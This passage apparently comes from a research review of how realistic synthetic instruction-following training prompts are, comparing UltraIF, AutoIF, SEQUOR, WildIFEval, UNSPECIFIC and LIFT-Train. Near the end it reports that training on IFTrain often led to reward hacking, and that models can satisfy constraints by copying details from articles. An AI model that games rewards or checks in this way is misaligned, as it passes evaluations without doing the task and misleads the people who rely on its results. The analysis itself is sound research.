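Here $p(a)$ is the share of tasks with a constraint of type $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share with both types. Suppose 20% of tasks set a persona and 30% set a tone. Chance alone would put both in 6% of tasks, so if 9% had both, the PMI would be $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. (These percentages are invented.)

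Only a few pairs of constraint types had a PMI above zero. Persona and Role occurred with Style and Tone slightly more often than chance predicts, which makes sense because a character usually has a way of speaking. Format and Structure rarely occurred with Persona and Role or with Style and Tone, so users who request a table are less likely than average to also ask for Shakespeare's tone. Editing rarely occurred with Focus / Emphasis. Since most pairs of different types fell below zero, users may tend to set several constraints of the same type, like the user who wanted a poem to mention the puppy's spots and include dialogue from the new family.

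A script that draws constraint types independently would give a pointwise mutual information (PMI) near zero for every pair. Compatibility rules don't fix this, because they remove contradictory pairs but leave unlikely ones. UltraIF's composer takes the constraints already in a prompt as input, and its training prompts contain the combinations that users chose, so it could learn which constraints tend to occur together. The UltraIF paper doesn't report whether it did.

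How well a constraint fits its request is harder to measure because it depends on both. In an original user prompt, the fit is realistic however strange the request, because a user wrote both. AutoIF pairs constraints with requests at random, so the fit may not be realistic.

A solvability check like the one in ComplexIF doesn't help much either. It removes most impossible combinations, but plenty of possible ones are pointless.

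The judges in *SEQUOR* come closer to measuring whether a constraint fits its task. They decide whether the constraint limits how the model should answer, whether it belongs to a different topic, and whether it applies to the type of output the task requires. *SEQUOR* used these questions to choose widely applicable constraints, but a judge could also answer them for 500 prompts from UltraIF and 500 from AutoIF, and UltraIF would probably do better.

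### Wording and naturalness

Real users make mistakes and phrase things loosely, and a dataset built only from the decomposed constraints would lose their wording. In one worked example that Ferraz and colleagues gave GPT-4, a user asks for a paragraph about a skin disease in "simple english that couldbe understand" by people with no medical background. The decomposition turns this into an instruction to use simple language for easy comprehension.

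UltraIF gives more realistic prompts because its composer learns to reproduce users' original prompts. Its published examples suggest that the composer picked up some of the users' habits. It extends a question about Merkle trees, a data structure used in blockchains, with "to a 10 years old", which a template would be unlikely to produce. It also changes "Write a homepage" to "Write me a homepage". Six chosen examples can't establish how often this happens.

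Of these studies, only *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) includes a human test of naturalness. It studies back-translation, which tends to copy details from the finished text that a user usually wouldn't know when asking for it. For instance, from a news article about student protests in Alaska, a model wrote a constraint to name the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organizer.

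Their solution has two parts:

1. **Common constraints.** A program finds a second article on a similar subject, and the model writes constraints that both articles satisfy. The constraint about the Alaskan association becomes a request to describe how the protests were organized, including the role of student government or community groups.
2. **Selective hardening.** Some common constraints are so vague that almost any article meets them, such as "Include detailed accounts of the middle portion of events". To find these, a model writes an article from the main task without seeing the constraints. Any constraint that this article already meets is too easy, and the model replaces it with a harder one.

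For the human test, crowd workers wrote constraints for 25 news-writing tasks. Two people with master's degrees in computer science then compared these with constraints from four versions of the method and decided which looked more natural. Each made 100 comparisons. The table also shows what share of the model-written constraints GPT-5 Mini satisfied. All figures are percentages.

| Model-written constraints | Human-written more natural | Tie | Model-written more natural | Satisfied by GPT-5 Mini |
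|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one article | 59 | 5 | 36 | 89.7 |
| Common to two articles | 40 | 14 | 46 | 95.1 |
| Common, all hardened | 48 | 3 | 49 | 71.8 |
| Common, only the easy ones hardened | 41 | 11 | 48 | 78.2 |

Human-written constraints beat those from a single article by 59 to 36. Constraints common to two articles did better than the single-article ones, and after selective hardening they were slightly ahead of the human-written ones, by 48 to 41.

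The test is too small to support much more than that. The two people gave the same answer 60% of the time, for a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Each row rests on 50 judgements of 25 tasks, so the lead of 48 to 41 is a matter of three or four judgements, and even 59 to 36 could be chance. (Fifty judgements can only give even percentages, and several of these are odd, so the paper must have counted in some other way.)

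The human-written constraints weren't very natural either. Crowd workers were paid to invent them for somebody else's task, so a constraint can do better than theirs without being typical of what users ask for. The model-written lists also had 39 constraints each, while a typical constrained prompt has three or four.

Sharma and colleagues tested neither splitting nor templates, so their results don't show whether UltraIF's prompts are more natural than AutoIF's, though the same test would work well for that comparison. The results do suggest that ordinary back-translation produces somewhat unnatural prompts, and they suggest a way to improve it.

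### What changes between the log and the output

A pipeline like UltraIF starts with real prompts, but the prompts it produces may not be realistic. An and colleagues write that the composer captures the distribution of real-world instructions. However, they report no human ratings of naturalness and do not compare the constraints that the composer adds with those that users wrote.

Such a comparison would take fairly little work. One could remove a constraint from each of some set-aside ShareGPT prompts, have the composer add one back, and compare the types of the added and removed constraints. In the six published examples, only the request for five paragraphs clearly matches an IFEval type. That is encouraging, but An and colleagues presumably chose these examples to illustrate the method.

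Selection also changes the data before a composer sees any of it:

| Data | Log | What the selection removes |
|---|---|---|
| RealInstruct | ShareGPT | Other languages, code, harmful requests, and messages that need earlier context |
| WildIFEval | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Other languages, code, toxic language, and all but the most clearly constrained 10% |
| SEQUOR | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Other languages, unsafe constraints, content constraints, and constraints that suit few tasks or divide the judges |
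| UltraIF | ShareGPT | Prompts without constraints |

Removing code is a big change, since coding and software were the most common subjects in LMSYS-Chat-1M. An and colleagues don't mention a filter for code, and their splitting instructions list Java as a format constraint, so UltraIF's prompts may be more representative in this respect.

WildIFEval's certainty filter probably also favors prompts that use stock phrases to set constraints. The classifier's instructions list typical signs of a constraint, such as "write in the format of" and "avoid mentioning". Prompts with such phrases will tend to get a more confident "yes" than "Recommend me ten Chinese books", which also sets constraints. Fewer than 1% of the log's conversations remained after all the filtering.

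SEQUOR leaves out content constraints, which is sensible for a benchmark that reuses constraints. But content constraints are the most common kind in WildIFEval, which comes from the same log, so SEQUOR's pool is unrepresentative even though real users wrote every constraint in it.

Both logs also date mostly from 2023, so they may not reflect what people ask for now, especially from agents that can act for them.

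The composer can also move away from real requests, because it can add constraints indefinitely. Its training prompts had as many constraints as users typed, but after several rounds it may be extending prompts longer than almost any it learned from. Sharma and colleagues raise a related objection to methods based on splitting, that "not many users are willing to type lots of constraints manually". If so, real prompts can't supply many complex examples, and a pipeline has to invent the complexity. Sharma and colleagues also group UltraIF with methods that make prompts harder regardless of whether the constraints are natural. That seems a little unfair, since the composer learns from constraints that users chose, though An and colleagues haven't shown how well this works.

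Prompts written by people can still be unlike typical user prompts. Human experts wrote every prompt in *AdvancedIF*, but the paper kept only prompts that made a model fail and avoided ones with ambiguous intentions. Real users' requests are often ambiguous, and many are easy.

### Replies in defense of splitting

A defender of UltraIF could accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the alternative is worse. A filtered sample of what users want is probably closer to the real distribution than a list that covers 6.3% of it. Filters for language, code and certainty distort how often different constraints appear but leave many kinds in the data, whereas a script limited to IFEval's list can never generate a request for both sides of an argument.

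The number of constraints is also easy to control. A developer could run the composer once on some seeds, three times on others and not at all on the rest, to match the constraint counts in a log. This would probably lower performance only slightly, since extra rounds of composing added less than two points in An and colleagues' experiment.

Long lists of constraints are also more common outside ordinary chat, as in the developers' instructions that Qi and colleagues collected. A composer trained on such instructions could write long prompts without leaving the range of its training data, but it would need a splitter that can handle conditions and priorities.

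Most of the selection biases are also fairly easy to fix. Developers can use newer logs, include code and other languages, and sample constraint types in the proportions that users ask for. But developers who use templates could also make their constraint types more realistic, either by writing templates for the most common real requests about length and format or by taking constraints directly from a log, as SEQUOR did. Choosing a constraint for each request would still be a problem.

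I expect UltraIF's prompts to be more realistic than templated ones in the types of constraints they use and how well those constraints fit the request. I'm much less sure about the number of constraints, which depends mostly on the developer's settings, or about the wording, since a model can rewrite a template to sound natural.

### Realistic prompts and useful ones

A realistic prompt isn't necessarily a good one to train on, because models may already handle the most common requests well, and a rare request may expose a weakness.

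In WildIFEval, Lior and colleagues tested 14 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. The strongest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, broke at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of tasks. Models did well on Focus / Emphasis, one of the two most common constraint categories, and worst on Length, followed by Format and Structure. Many failures involved exact counts, such as a script that had to be 300 words long.

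Templates cover length and format constraints best, so templated training could help with real constraints that models often break, even if most of its prompts look artificial. However, DeepSeek-V3 judged all the responses, and LLM judges can be poor at counting, so some of the length failures may be the judge's mistakes.

As the number of constraints in a prompt rose, models met about the same share of them but were less likely to meet them all. Prompts with more constraints than users normally type may therefore be useful for training models to meet several at once.

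Natural constraints can also be too easy. In Sharma and colleagues' news tasks, the constraints common to two articles were among the most natural, but an article written without seeing them met more than half. Training on those would teach a model very little. Selective hardening lowered GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 95.1% to 78.2% with almost no loss of naturalness, so difficulty and naturalness don't always conflict.

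But unnatural constraints may do some harm. When a constraint contains details copied from an article, a model can satisfy it by pasting those details into its response. Sharma and colleagues checked for such copying by shortening each response to a quarter of its length and testing it against the constraints again. For GPT-5 Mini and constraints from a single article, the share of constraints met fell from 89.7% to 48.4%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a summary has to leave things out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on such constraints would encourage copying, but they haven't tested this.

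Models rank similarly on realistic and artificial tests. Lior and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between WildIFEval and IFEval, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was higher, at 0.96. The models varied widely in size, and the larger ones probably do better on almost everything. The result doesn't show that two training sets would rank the same way on both tests. Models that score well on IFEval can also do badly on unfamiliar constraints, as the IFBench results show.

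LIFT-Train, a set of 34,258 training tasks by Goldstein and colleagues, is the clearest example of prompts that are useful for training but unrealistic. A model generates the tasks from Wikipedia topics, including the document outlines and the constraints for each section. Few chat users would write prompts like these. But unlike most templated data, the tasks include many constraints on content, and 90% of the reward depends on constraints other than the outline. A response that meets every formatting rule but isn't a meaningful document receives almost no reward.

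Goldstein and colleagues compared LIFT-Train with IFTrain, the IFBench training set, whose constraints can be checked by programs. Training on IFTrain barely improved results on their own benchmark, often led to reward hacking, and lowered scores on AdvancedIF. Training on LIFT-Train greatly improved results on their benchmark, as expected given how similar the tasks are, and didn't lower scores on AdvancedIF. The benefit seems to come from rewarding the content that a task requires, which real prompts often do but synthetic ones can too.
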